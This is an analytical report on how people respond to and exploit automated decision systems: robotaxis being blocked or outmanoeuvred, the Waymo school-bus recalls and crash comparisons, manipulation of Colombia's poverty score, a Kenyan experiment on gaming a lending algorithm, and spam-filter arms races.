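Passengers also gave robotaxi companies a reason to make their cars less cautious. One woman told Bindley that she used to avoid Waymos downtown after one got stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people in China who had used robotaxis, mostly Baidu's Apollo Go. Over-cautious driving was among the riders' main complaints.

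Nobody has shown that exploitation caused Waymo to change how its cars drive. Bindley compares the cars to a nice guy tired of being taken advantage of, but Waymo didn't give that as a reason. Exploitation may still have contributed, because a car that lets every other driver go first also holds up the traffic behind it. The evidence for such a link is much better for Google's four-way stop in 2009. Showing it for 2025 would require Waymo's internal records of the problems its engineers were trying to solve.

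### School buses and other violations

The number of tickets is a poor way to check whether more assertive driving leads to more traffic offences. Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026) attributes more than three-quarters of Waymo's tickets in Austin to parking. In California, police could not ticket the Waymo in San Bruno because it had no driver, but a new law was about to change that. A rise in tickets in California could therefore reflect the new law rather than worse driving.

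The most serious violations involved school buses. US drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the software release that introduced a fault |
| 22 September 2025 | A Waymo in Atlanta drives around a school bus while children are getting off |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
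| 5–17 November 2025 | Waymo updates all affected cars |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 cars |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo in Austin passes a school bus after a remote assistant's mistake |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a new inquiry covering 2,895 cars |

Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its software is designed to avoid blocking buses and other vehicles that have priority, and that the August release changed how it predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, some cars stopped for a school bus, wrongly judged that they were blocking it, and drove on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and said that it had caused no collisions. Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes in the first months of the school year, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls,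 Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025).

Waymo did not want its cars to hold up traffic, both in the case of this fault and when it made their driving more assertive. But Waymo traced the fault to a change in prediction, and no published evidence connects the fault with the more assertive style. Bus drivers and children had not changed their behaviour, so this was an engineering mistake and not a response to exploitation.

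The January incident had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, reports that the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

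In November 2026, NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). There could be more incidents after the update even if it lowered the rate, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the update lasted almost a year. To work out the rate, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period.

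Waymo said it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because schools close for the summer and a car can illegally pass a school bus without getting a citation. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

Other problems in 2026 also have no proven link to assertive driving. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that described close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, and disruption to emergency services. NHTSA opened a separate investigation after a Waymo struck a child near a school in January. In June, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways (ABC13 Houston, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis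 due to software glitch*, 2026). The November recall also concerned closed freeway lanes.

### The insurance institute's crash comparison

The best independent comparison of crash rates comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies with self-driving cars had to report even tiny scrapes, while human drivers often don't report real crashes. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

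By this standard, driverless Waymos had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

Other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars. This is based on 13 crashes, so the true figure could be anywhere from 65% lower to 3% higher. The result doesn't support the old worry that overly cautious cars get rear-ended more often. But crash records leave out the many times when someone cuts in, the Waymo brakes and nobody gets hurt, so they are weak evidence of how often people exploit the cars.

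The comparison has other limits. Sorting the crashes required judgement, and many descriptions lacked detail. Almost half of the Waymos that crashed were empty, which partly explains why Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The study excluded freeways because driverless Waymos did not yet use them. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the study does not show how Waymo compares with a careful driver.

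The study also ends before the reports of assertive driving began, so it cannot show whether the change made the cars safer or more dangerous. Extending it would not be simple, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor incidents on 16 June 2025. A fall in reported crashes that summer could come from the new rule rather than from fewer crashes. David Harkey, the institute's president, said in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present data were not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

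### Measuring a complete loop

If Waymos now yield less, people may have become less willing to cut them off. There appear to be no published measurements of this, only mixed anecdotes. In the InsideEVs article, Riley Rojas still expects a Waymo to stop for her, while another Austin resident says that the cars have become "15% more aggressive", though people who notice such a change may not act differently around the cars.

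A study of the complete loop would have to measure road users' behaviour several times before a known software change and several times after it. At a few junctions, for example, researchers could record how often drivers go out of turn in front of a Waymo. They would need the same figures for ordinary cars, because roadworks or a police campaign could change everyone's behaviour. The effect of the new software is then

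(W_after − W_before) − (H_after − H_before),

where W is the rate at which drivers go out of turn in front of Waymos and H is the rate in front of human-driven cars.

Suppose drivers go out of turn in front of 20% of Waymos before the software change and 12% after it, while the rate for human-driven cars falls from 10% to 8%. The rate for Waymos fell by 8 percentage points, but 2 of those points probably reflect a general improvement, so the new software may explain the other 6. This assumes that both rates would have changed by the same amount without the new software, and several measurements before the release would help to check that.

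The measurements also need to continue for months. Waymo sent its school-bus update to its cars gradually over 12 days. During such a rollout, cars with the old and new software share the same streets, and other drivers cannot tell which version a car has. If drivers treat the two versions differently during the rollout, they must be reacting to how each car moves in front of them. Changes in drivers' behavior in later months could also reflect what they have learned from earlier encounters, friends or videos.

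Outsiders could collect much of this, as Zhang and colleagues did from their helicopter. Waymo's cars also already record the traffic around them. A new set of clips from before and after 2025 would let researchers repeat the cut-in study on recent driving, but the researchers would also need to know when the software changed, what changed and why. The school-bus recall report gives all three details for one fault, but Waymo has not published a similar account of how it made its cars more assertive.

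## Incidents in which people stopped robotaxis on purpose, and the response

Some people stop robotaxis on purpose to protest, amuse themselves, damage the car or get at the passenger. Drivers who cut in front of a Waymo, by contrast, usually want to get somewhere sooner, and they slow it only for a moment. Deliberate stops began while Waymo was still testing. In Chandler, Arizona, where it started trying out its vans in 2017, people attacked driverless vehicles nearly two dozen times in two years, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Wielding Rocks and Knives, Arizonans Attack Self-Driving Cars*.

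### The traffic-cone protests of 2023

In July 2023, Safe Street Rebel, a San Francisco group that campaigns for cycling, walking and public transport, began stopping empty robotaxis by putting traffic cones on them. The group wanted to draw attention to an upcoming vote by California's Public Utilities Commission on whether Waymo and Cruise could expand across the city and charge fares.

A reporter from Mission Local (2023) went out with four members on the fourth night of the protest and watched them stop three cars. On their best night, the members had stopped cars about ten times, sometimes the same car more than once. They had learned that a company team could arrive within ten minutes to free a car.

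The group said robotaxis blocked buses and emergency vehicles, added to traffic and were a "surveillance nightmare" (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). It also objected to companies using the city as a testing ground (KQED, 2023, *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*). Others shared some of these complaints. The city's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said her department had logged 66 incidents involving the cars since May 2022. Some cars had run over fire hoses or blocked fire engines.

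Waymo called the protest vandalism, said the group misunderstood how its cars worked, and promised to report interference to the police. Cruise pointed to its free rides for late-night workers and its meal deliveries to people short of food. Both companies told NPR, which produced the KQED story, that their cars were far safer than human drivers. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the cars block buses and fire engines.

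Every car the protesters stopped became another obstacle. The city's transport agency said it did not endorse anything that might disable more robotaxis, because disabled cars got in the way of emergency crews and public transport. To limit the disruption, the group made it a rule to avoid bus stops, junctions and cars with passengers. Dark windows once kept members from seeing a woman inside a Waymo, and she swore at them.

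The protest took up very little of the companies' driving time but drew wide publicity. That summer Cruise ran about 300 cars in the city at night and Waymo about 100. Ten stops of ten minutes each would add up to 100 minutes, about 0.4% of the time that 400 cars spend on the road in an hour. One of the group's posts had 4.6 million views, and about 35 media outlets asked for interviews.

The commission approved the expansion in August by three votes to one. Soon afterwards a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles made Cruise halve its fleet. That was the only restriction that followed that month, and it was a response to the crash rather than to the cone protests.

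### Why the cars stop

Mission Local reported that robotaxis treat cones as a sign of an emergency or a closed road. Neither Waymo nor Cruise told NPR why a cone could disable its cars. Ziwen Wan, who co-wrote the study of boxes and bicycles beside the road, told NPR that developers make the software as cautious as possible because "a safety violation would be very serious". He had not studied either company's software.

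The protesters used real cones, some marked with the name of PG&E, the local power company, whose crews might well put cones in the road for a good reason. To ignore only the protesters' cones, a car would have to determine why each cone was there.

Suppose a fleet meets 100,000 genuine sets of cones for every ten that someone put out just to stop a car. A program that recognises nine of the ten false sets and wrongly dismisses 0.1% of the genuine ones would free nine cars and send 100 into places where people may be working. These numbers are invented, but any such program has the same problem as long as genuine cones are far more common.

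After California's freeway ban and the recall over closed lanes, Waymo would also find it hard to defend an update that made its cars less likely to stop for cones.

The rule against hitting people is even stricter. A robotaxi cannot distinguish an attacker from a drunk or someone who has dropped their keys, and driving into the person would be wrong in almost every case. Anyone willing to stand in the road can therefore block a robotaxi for as long as they like.

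### Blocking cars with passengers inside

Some people stop robotaxis on purpose, whereas the pedestrian in the crosswalk game described earlier delays the car only as a side effect of crossing. 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic* reports that two men in San Francisco stood in front of a Waymo to ask its passenger for her number and would not move when she told them to. The Washington Post spoke to four passengers, three of them women, whose cars people had followed, obstructed or tried to enter. Slashdot's *Some Passengers Riding in Waymo's Driverless Cars Face Uncomfortable Situations* quotes one of them describing a man who tried to get in at a red light and briefly showed what looked like a knife.

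In the worst documented case, two men stopped a Waymo in San Francisco late at night on 9 May 2026, climbed on it and smashed its windows while the passenger, Sherman Watson, sat in the front. He asked Waymo's remote support staff to move the car, but they declined, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026). The attack lasted about ten minutes, Barmann reports, and Watson could not sound the horn. He reported a possible cut from the glass and later sought therapy.

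Moving the car could have crushed one of the men, and a remote worker watching through cameras might not have seen where everyone was. But a car usually stops because stopping is safe, and it was not safe for Watson. In the braking calculation earlier in the report, F, the harm from an unnecessary stop, was small, such as lost time. When a passenger is under attack, F may include serious injury.

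That might justify letting a car reverse or drive around an attacker when the way is clear, but not driving into somebody. A button that let passengers order the car forward would be riskier, because frightened passengers could misjudge the situation and others could press it as a joke.

Large crowds have also stopped robotaxis, often for unclear reasons. In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco destroyed a Waymo, and it was unclear whether the cause was hostility to robotaxis or a celebration that got out of hand (Fortune, 2024). In September 2025, police went to the city's Marina district at about 2 a.m. after men climbed on a Waymo to cheers. At one point, three Waymos had stalled there, according to *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California* (Wang, 2025).

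Pranks may do the most harm to other road users. In September 2026, a man repeatedly jumped in front of a Tesla Cybercab, which stopped every time, according to Carscoops' *PSA*. A Jeep got stuck behind it and had to change lanes. The Cybercab was right to stop, but if the Jeep's driver had been looking away, stopping could have led to a crash.

### Denver, autumn 2026

Waymo opened its Denver service in September 2026. Within weeks, a man in a Toyota Corolla began stopping in front of its cars, placing traffic cones around them and throwing eggs. Waymo counted at least 30 such incidents by late November. Its investigator had reported seven of them to the police, according to Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026). Tangermann dates all seven to October.

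Waymo took the cars out of service for cleaning, which cost about $2,000. It is unclear from the reports how many episodes that covers. The average would be $67 for 30 episodes or $286 for seven. Neither figure includes the fares Waymo lost while the cars were off the road.

The district attorney's office declined to bring charges. "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed," said its spokesman, Matt Jablow. Waymo disagrees, and counts the cleaning and the lost service as damage. Jablow also said his office was collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the city attorney on a legal way to stop the man. When Stumpf summarised the case on 3 December in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, the man was still unidentified and uncharged.

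The police had photographs and video of him, and they had traced the Corolla to the company that leased it out. Waymo's cameras had worked as well as Waymo could reasonably expect, but the evidence was still not enough to identify him.

### Whether the 2023 method still works

Tangermann links the Denver man's cones to the ones protesters used in 2023. The protesters put a cone on the robotaxi itself, while the Denver man first blocked the road with his Corolla, which would also hold up a human driver, and then placed cones around the Waymo. A human driver could have got out and picked up the cones once the Corolla had gone.

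The Denver case therefore shows that cones can still help to trap a Waymo in 2026, but not whether the protesters' method would still work. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) describes the closest later case, in which a man allegedly put a cone on a Waymo's sensors in July 2025, but it does not mention whether the car could still drive. GM has since closed Cruise's robotaxi business, so nobody can retest the method on Cruise's cars, the other half of the 2023 fleet.

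The lack of recent reports is weak evidence about whether a cone still stops a Waymo car. Waymo may have fixed the problem, or the protesters may have stopped after the vote. A video of a car that kept driving with a cone on it would also be much less popular than a video of one that froze.

Waymo made its cars more assertive over the same three years, so it would also be wrong to conclude from Denver that the company adapts slowly. Engineers can make the cars more assertive without teaching them to ignore cones. A $2,000 cleaning bill may also give Waymo little reason to make a risky software change, since its fleet now drives about 4 million miles a week, according to Stumpf.

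A company can therefore know about this weakness for years and reasonably decide not to remove it. Here the company has responded mostly by means other than changing the model, whereas the theory of feedback loops described earlier assumes that the designer retrains the model after people respond.

### Remote staff, recovery crews and cameras

A remote worker can look at the camera images and tell a stuck car what to do, which avoids the trouble with a general rule about cones. Workers only have to check the doubtful cases, which in the example above are the 109 sets of cones the program would flag, 100 of them genuine. But remote workers make mistakes, as the assistant in Michigan did with the school bus, and somebody on the street can put the cone back.

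Stopping a car remotely is easier than moving one. In a California case described by InsideEVs, Waymo's staff saw what they took for a gun in a car carrying two 15-year-olds. They disabled the car and told the passengers it was having trouble while the police got into position. The gun turned out to be a toy that fires gel balls. Staff could help by keeping the car where it was, but being in a car that stayed still was what endangered Watson.

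When remote help fails, a crew has to drive out. Ten minutes is a good response time for an empty car on a quiet street, but the whole attack on Watson lasted about that long. A crew also cannot do much against a crowd. Fortune (2025) reported that people burned several Waymos during the Los Angeles protests over immigration raids in June 2025, and that the company withdrew its cars from the city centre but kept serving the rest of the area. No passengers or employees were hurt. Withdrawing the cars worked, but it left the city centre without the service.

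People can also stop robotaxis by ordering them. Riley Walz, a San Francisco "tech prankster", got 50 people to order Waymos to the same street at once, according to Hong (2026). The cars piled up, and Waymo disabled rides until the next morning. The remedy is for the booking system to limit how many cars it sends to one place. No change to the driving model would have prevented the incident, because the cars were doing what customers had asked.

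Waymo's cars carry up to 29 cameras (Michigan Public, 2026), and police have used such video in other investigations, including a hit-and-run in Los Angeles. Alessandro Acquisti, a professor at MIT, accepts that companies may have legal duties to report crimes, but worries that they could use those duties as a pretext for collecting identifiable data on everyone with no particular purpose. People on the pavement have not agreed to any of this, a complaint Safe Street Rebel also made in 2023.

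Waymo also controls who sees the video. Watson, the victim of the May 2026 attack, asked for the footage, but the company refused, saying he had given no proper legal justification. Barmann reports that the police could not seek a warrant for it unless Waymo, as the owner of the damaged car, wanted to press charges.

### Police, prosecutors and lawsuits

Prosecutors have acted mainly when somebody broke something.

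| Case | What the authorities did |
|---|---|
| San Francisco cone protests, July 2023 | Police had not said whether it was a crime when Mission Local's report appeared |
| Four San Francisco incidents, July and August 2025 | Prosecutors charged a man with four counts of vandalism |
| Attack on Watson's car, May 2026 | Police classified it as "malicious mischief" |
| East Hollywood attack, July 2026 | Police arrested a man on suspicion of vandalism |
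| Denver cones and eggs, autumn 2026 | Prosecutors had brought no charges by 3 December |

In the 2025 case, the man allegedly damaged tyres, a mirror and a sensor. In the last incident, he allegedly stamped on a windscreen until it caved in, with a passenger inside. Three of the four counts concerned damage worth more than $400. The charges also allege that he was on release in other cases at the time, including one over damage to a Waymo.

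The arrest in East Hollywood followed an attack that a bystander filmed, according to MyNewsLA's *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026). In Austin, police only made a group move away from a Waymo, according to Motor1. A woman who had confronted the group said one of the men hurt her finger when he grabbed her phone, and she thought the officers did not take it seriously.

Vandalism laws apply more clearly to breaking a robotaxi's windscreen than to stopping the car with a cone, because a ten-minute stop may cause no damage, even if it terrifies a passenger and holds up a bus. Prosecutors could use laws against obstructing traffic or holding people against their will, but the published accounts of these cases include no example of this. Safe Street Rebel's members stayed anonymous because they did not know whether their actions were legal.

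Waymo has also sued people over damage to its cars. A lawsuit does not require a prosecutor, which may be important in Denver, where officials regard the case as a civil matter. But Waymo has to know whom to sue. Legal fees would also far exceed a $2,000 claim, so Waymo would be suing to deter others or to get a court order against the man.

Penalties worked in the one-lane bridge experiment, but every offender there was penalized in the next round, whereas the Denver man had gone unpunished about 30 times.

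### What official rules require after sale

Three sets of rules are relevant to a carmaker whose cars face new attacks after they go on sale, but none was written to address people stopping cars with traffic cones.

UN Regulation 155 comes closest to accounting for attackers who adapt. As Hong explains, it requires carmakers in many countries to maintain a certified system for managing cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life. Carmakers must watch for new attacks, respond to them, and check whether their existing protections still work. They must report the results at least once a year to the authority that approved the vehicle.

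The regulation defines cybersecurity in terms of threats to a vehicle's electrical and electronic parts. This clearly covers breaking into the car's software, but probably not putting a cone in the road, which leaves the electronics working as intended. The United States does not apply the regulation, but California has its own rule requiring makers of self-driving cars to show that they can safely monitor, update and maintain their fleets and that they follow federal cybersecurity guidance. Hong points out that Walz's prank succeeded despite this rule.

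Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lives. The systems must resist outsiders who try to change their behavior by exploiting weaknesses, and makers should address attacks such as adversarial examples where appropriate. The article also covers feedback loops, but it uses the term more narrowly than this report does, for systems that keep learning after sale and may learn from their own biased outputs.

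Article 15 does not apply directly to cars. They fall under the EU's separate vehicle-approval laws, and the Act requires the European Commission to take requirements such as Article 15 into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Under the original timetable, the Act's requirements for high-risk AI would apply from August 2026 to uses such as credit scoring and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed moving these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Neither timetable would by itself make Article 15 binding on robotaxi makers.

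In the US, the main tool is the recall. Federal law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to notify NHTSA and the owners and to fix it for free, and NHTSA can order a recall if the manufacturer refuses. The legal test is whether the vehicle's design or performance creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, deaths or injuries, with no exception for weaknesses that only an attacker would expose. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep over the internet.

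Zoox's recall over hard braking showed that too much caution can also count as a defect, but its cars had braked in ways that could cause a crash. A Waymo that waits behind a cone is doing what its maker intended, so NHTSA would have to argue that the waiting itself was an unreasonable risk. The agency might have a stronger case over passengers who cannot get away from an attack, though there is no sign so far that it has tried to make it.

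### What incident reports leave out

We know about most of these cases because someone filmed them, and people tend to film funny or frightening events. The AI Incident Database's entry on the attack on Watson relies on a single newspaper story published two months later. If Watson had not spoken to a reporter, there might be no public account of the attack.

A case in Denver gives a rare indication of how many incidents go unreported. Waymo knew of at least 30 episodes of one man egging its cars but reported seven to the police, so a researcher who relied on police reports would have missed about three-quarters of them. Waymo's count also leaves out people who briefly stood in front of a car and attempts to stop a car that it drove around.

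The counts also cannot show whether the problem is growing. Chandler had nearly two dozen attacks in two years and Denver had 30 episodes in about three months, but one man probably caused all of Denver's, and the two cities had very different fleets. Calculating a useful rate requires the number of deliberate stops, including brief ones, and the miles driven in the same city over the same months. Waymo has both figures but has not published the rate. Denver is poorly placed to demand it because its transport department says it has no regulatory role over how Waymo operates there, according to CBS News' *Driverless Waymo cars coming to Denver*.

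## Field evidence from lending, welfare, spam filtering and navigation

Governments, researchers and email companies have published records of how people respond to a scoring rule or a learned model, and these are better than the records for driving. Some cover the years before and after people learned how a rule worked.

### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s, Colombia used a poverty score to decide who could get subsidised health insurance. Interviewers asked families about their members, housing, utilities, education and income, and a computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 for the poorest to 100 for the best off. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified. The program used a fixed formula rather than a learned model, but people have the same reasons to respond to either.

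Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the records of about 18 million people in urban areas from 1994 to 2003. In the first few years, there was no reliable sign of unusual scores at the eligibility threshold of 47. Some time after July 1997, the national government explained the scoring formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, many more people scored just below the threshold than just above it, and the difference grew until 2003.

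Local politicians seem to have also used the system to win votes before 1998, through interviews. Many people then believed that an interview was enough to get benefits, and the number of interviews rose sharply before the 1997 mayoral elections. Those surges disappeared after 1998. Camacho and Conover argue that politicians switched from interviewing people to lowering scores once the formula made that easy.

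A recession in 1999 made many Colombians poorer, but it does not explain the break at 47. National household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody could gain benefits by lying, have no such break. Camacho and Conover also ruled out the formula as the cause, because they scored all of the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found no jump at the threshold.

They also recalculated people's scores from the recorded answers. Most matched the original scores, so the cheating had usually involved changing the answers rather than the final score. About 415,000 people had answers almost identical to those of another family interviewed in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97% scored below the threshold, compared with about half of people in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single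 day, and all of them scored 31.

Camacho and Conover estimate that about 3 million people had their scores changed, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. The cost was about 7% of the health and social security budget. They call this a rough calculation. Some of the money may have reached poor families the formula had missed.

In the theory of strategic classification, applicants spend money or effort to change their own features, but in Colombia much of the evidence points to officials, who could easily change a family's answers and hope for votes in return. The break at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were closer, and this link appeared only in interviews from the six months before an election. A designer who considered only how hard it was for families to change their own features would have badly underestimated the response.

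*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites an experiment in Indonesia that added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census. In a later survey, people under-reported owning one by 16%, apparently to seem poorer.

Colombia began using a new questionnaire and formula in 2003, about five years after the break appeared. This time the government kept the formula secret, and it restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities. But Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study that found individuals were still manipulating the system.

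### Paying people in Kenya to game an algorithm

The Colombian records show a response to a rule, but nobody chose at random who would learn the formula. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight ran an experiment in Nairobi that controlled what people knew. They modelled it on apps that offer small loans based on how applicants use their phones. Around that time, 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Fraud was already a problem. One man studied a lender's approvals for several months, worked out its rule and took $30,000 in a day.

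*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) is the latest full account of an experiment that paid people according to what an algorithm guessed about them. The researchers used these payments because financial regulations prevented them from lending money. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners, whose phones ran an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts.

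The experiment had three kinds of week:

- **Control weeks:** participants got a fixed payment, so the app recorded their normal behaviour.
- **Simple challenges:** the app paid them to change one behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers chose the behaviour and the rate at random.
- **Complex challenges:** the app paid up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that the participant had a certain characteristic, such as a high income.

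The simple challenges measured how hard each behaviour was to manipulate. Suppose a person would normally send x₀ texts a week and gets β cents for each one. Björkegren and colleagues assumed that sending x texts instead costs the person ½c(x − x₀)² cents in money and effort. Each extra text then costs more than the one before, and the person does best by stopping when the next text would cost as much as it earns:

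x = x₀ + β/c.

A small c means the behaviour is easy to manipulate. For sending texts, the estimate of c was 0.035, so one cent per text should lead to about 29 extra texts a week. For making calls, it was 0.48, so one cent per call should lead to only about two extra calls. Incoming texts and calls, which depend on other people, were harder to change than outgoing ones, and complicated measures, such as how much the number of texts varied from day to day, were much harder.

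Participants differed in how easily they could game the app. Someone better at it than 90% of participants could change their behaviour twice as easily as someone better than only 10%. The algorithm could therefore misidentify someone skilled at gaming the app as a high earner. If everyone responded equally, manipulation would do little damage, because the designer could subtract the same amount from everybody's score.

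The researchers trained an ordinary rule on people's normal behaviour. They also trained a robust rule, which allowed for the changes that the rule itself would cause. These were the two rules for guessing income, in cents per action:

| Behaviour | Ordinary rule | Robust rule | Cost of manipulation (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a call | +0.625 | +0.542 | 0.480 |
| Sending a text | −0.395 | −0.107 | 0.035 |
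| Receiving a text | +0.065 | 0 | 0.037 |
| Sending or receiving a text in the evening | 0 | −0.121 | 0.057 |

High earners made more calls and sent fewer texts. The ordinary rule relied heavily on the number of texts sent, which people can easily reduce, so the robust rule gave it about a quarter as much weight. The weight on calls hardly changed.

### What happened when people knew the rule

Some participants in the complex challenges knew only which characteristic the app was trying to guess, while others also saw the rule and got help that real borrowers rarely get. This second group received the formula in plain language and a calculator with sliders that showed what they would earn for different behaviour, according to the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026).

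Among participants who saw the rule, 75.4% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 38.5% among those who knew the goal but did not see the rule.

The next table shows the typical error in payments, meaning the difference between what people received and what they should have received given their real characteristics. The average covers all the characteristics and gives large errors more weight.

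| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Participants did not see the rule | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Participants saw the rule | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Revealing the ordinary rule increased its error by 23%. Revealing the robust rule instead would produce an error only 9.3% above that of the secret ordinary rule. Among people who saw the rule, the robust rule's error was 11% smaller than the ordinary rule's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.495).

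The 2020 version of the study by Björkegren and colleagues reported a similar improvement of 13%, but it used only 468 weekly results from participants who saw a rule. The improvement persisted in the 2025 version, which used 2,544.

Neither rule was very accurate, though. The typical error was about as large as the average payment, which was about $4. Phone use explained less than 3% of the differences in participants' incomes. A lender with years of repayment records might start with a much better model, and the benefit of allowing for manipulation could then be larger or smaller.

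The model of people's costs correctly predicted that the robust rule would do better than the ordinary one when revealed, but it greatly overestimated the ordinary rule's error, predicting $7.78 when the actual figure was $4.64. For the robust rule it predicted $4.02, close to the actual $4.13.

The researchers used preliminary cost estimates during the experiment, and some of the early rules contained a calculation error. They estimate that the median rule they used still achieved 90% of the improvement expected from the corrected version.

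Measuring how hard each behaviour was to change required months of payments to participants, which many companies would not want to make. Björkegren and colleagues tried a cheaper method, asking 171 people to guess how much Kenyans would change each behaviour. The guesses correlated only weakly with the measured difficulty (0.30). In a simulation, a rule based on the guesses still predicted income better than the ordinary rule did, but it predicted intelligence no better.

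The researchers only simulated retraining a rule on behaviour that people had already changed in response to it, so the experiment did not test a full feedback loop. In the simulation, the retrained rule did nearly as well as the robust one after about four rounds, but further rounds made it worse. For intelligence, it eventually did worse than it would have without retraining.

### More than two decades of spam filtering

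Spam filters and spammers have adapted to each other over far more rounds than any experiment has covered. *"In vivo" spam filtering* (Fawcett, 2003) describes the early rounds. Early spam had predictable subject lines, so email programs blocked messages that contained them. When filters started searching the whole message for suspicious words, spammers disguised the words in ways a reader would hardly notice. Filters then began removing the disguises and treating them as further evidence of spam. Spammers also added ordinary words to confuse filters that relied on word statistics, as the simulated spammer of Dalvi and colleagues did a year later.

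Much of the change in spam was unrelated to filters. In April 2003, spammers advertised playing cards showing Iraq's most wanted men. The campaign was huge but soon faded, and its words stopped being useful for identifying spam. A filter trained the month before would have missed those words even if no spammer had tried to avoid it. A fall in a filter's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that someone has adapted to it.

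The proportion of spam also varied from day to day, ranging from 32% to 90% in one person's record of a month's email that Fawcett cites. One filter could therefore look better than another on one day's mail and worse on the next, even if neither the software nor the spammers' tricks had changed.

Filters still worked well. In *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, Cormack and Lynam tested 11 versions of six public filters on 49,086 messages that one person received between August 2003 and March 2004. The filters processed the messages in their original order and got feedback as they went. If the messages had been shuffled, a filter could have learned from spammers' later tricks before classifying earlier messages. The filters could remove 98% of the spam while losing 0.1% of the legitimate mail.

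The newest figures come from the companies that run the filters. According to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute and stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. If it missed one in 1,000, about 10,000 unwanted emails would still get through every minute, or about 14 million a day.

Google has used the 99.9% figure for years. It also appears in an older ITPro article, *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning*, which reports that 50–70% of the messages Gmail received were spam. The steady figure could mean that Google has kept up with spammers, but these figures cannot show whether Gmail does better than the filters of 2004, because Google can only count the spam it recognises and the figures leave out legitimate mail that Gmail blocks by mistake.

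Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, about the 2024 holiday season, credits a new language model with blocking 20% more spam. This is hard to reconcile with Google's 99.9% figure, because a filter that already stops 99.9% of spam has only 0.1% left to catch. The two figures must be based on different definitions of spam or different starting points. Google also said users reported 35% fewer scams in their inboxes than in the same month a year earlier. This figure is more informative because it reflects what got through, although users do not notice or report every scam.

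Attackers change their material quickly. In a security white paper, Google reported that 63% of the malicious documents it blocks differ from one day to the next. Attackers may make some of these changes automatically, whether or not Gmail has blocked the previous version, so the figure is better evidence of how quickly they change documents than of whether they learn from being blocked.

Spammers and the developers of spam filters have changed what they do as well as how fast they do it. Filters have moved from lists of words to models trained on enormous numbers of messages and user reports. Spammers now send harmful attachments and try to steal passwords, as well as sending advertisements. Spam is still profitable despite the filters, but it has not made email unusable.

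### False reports and a false traffic jam

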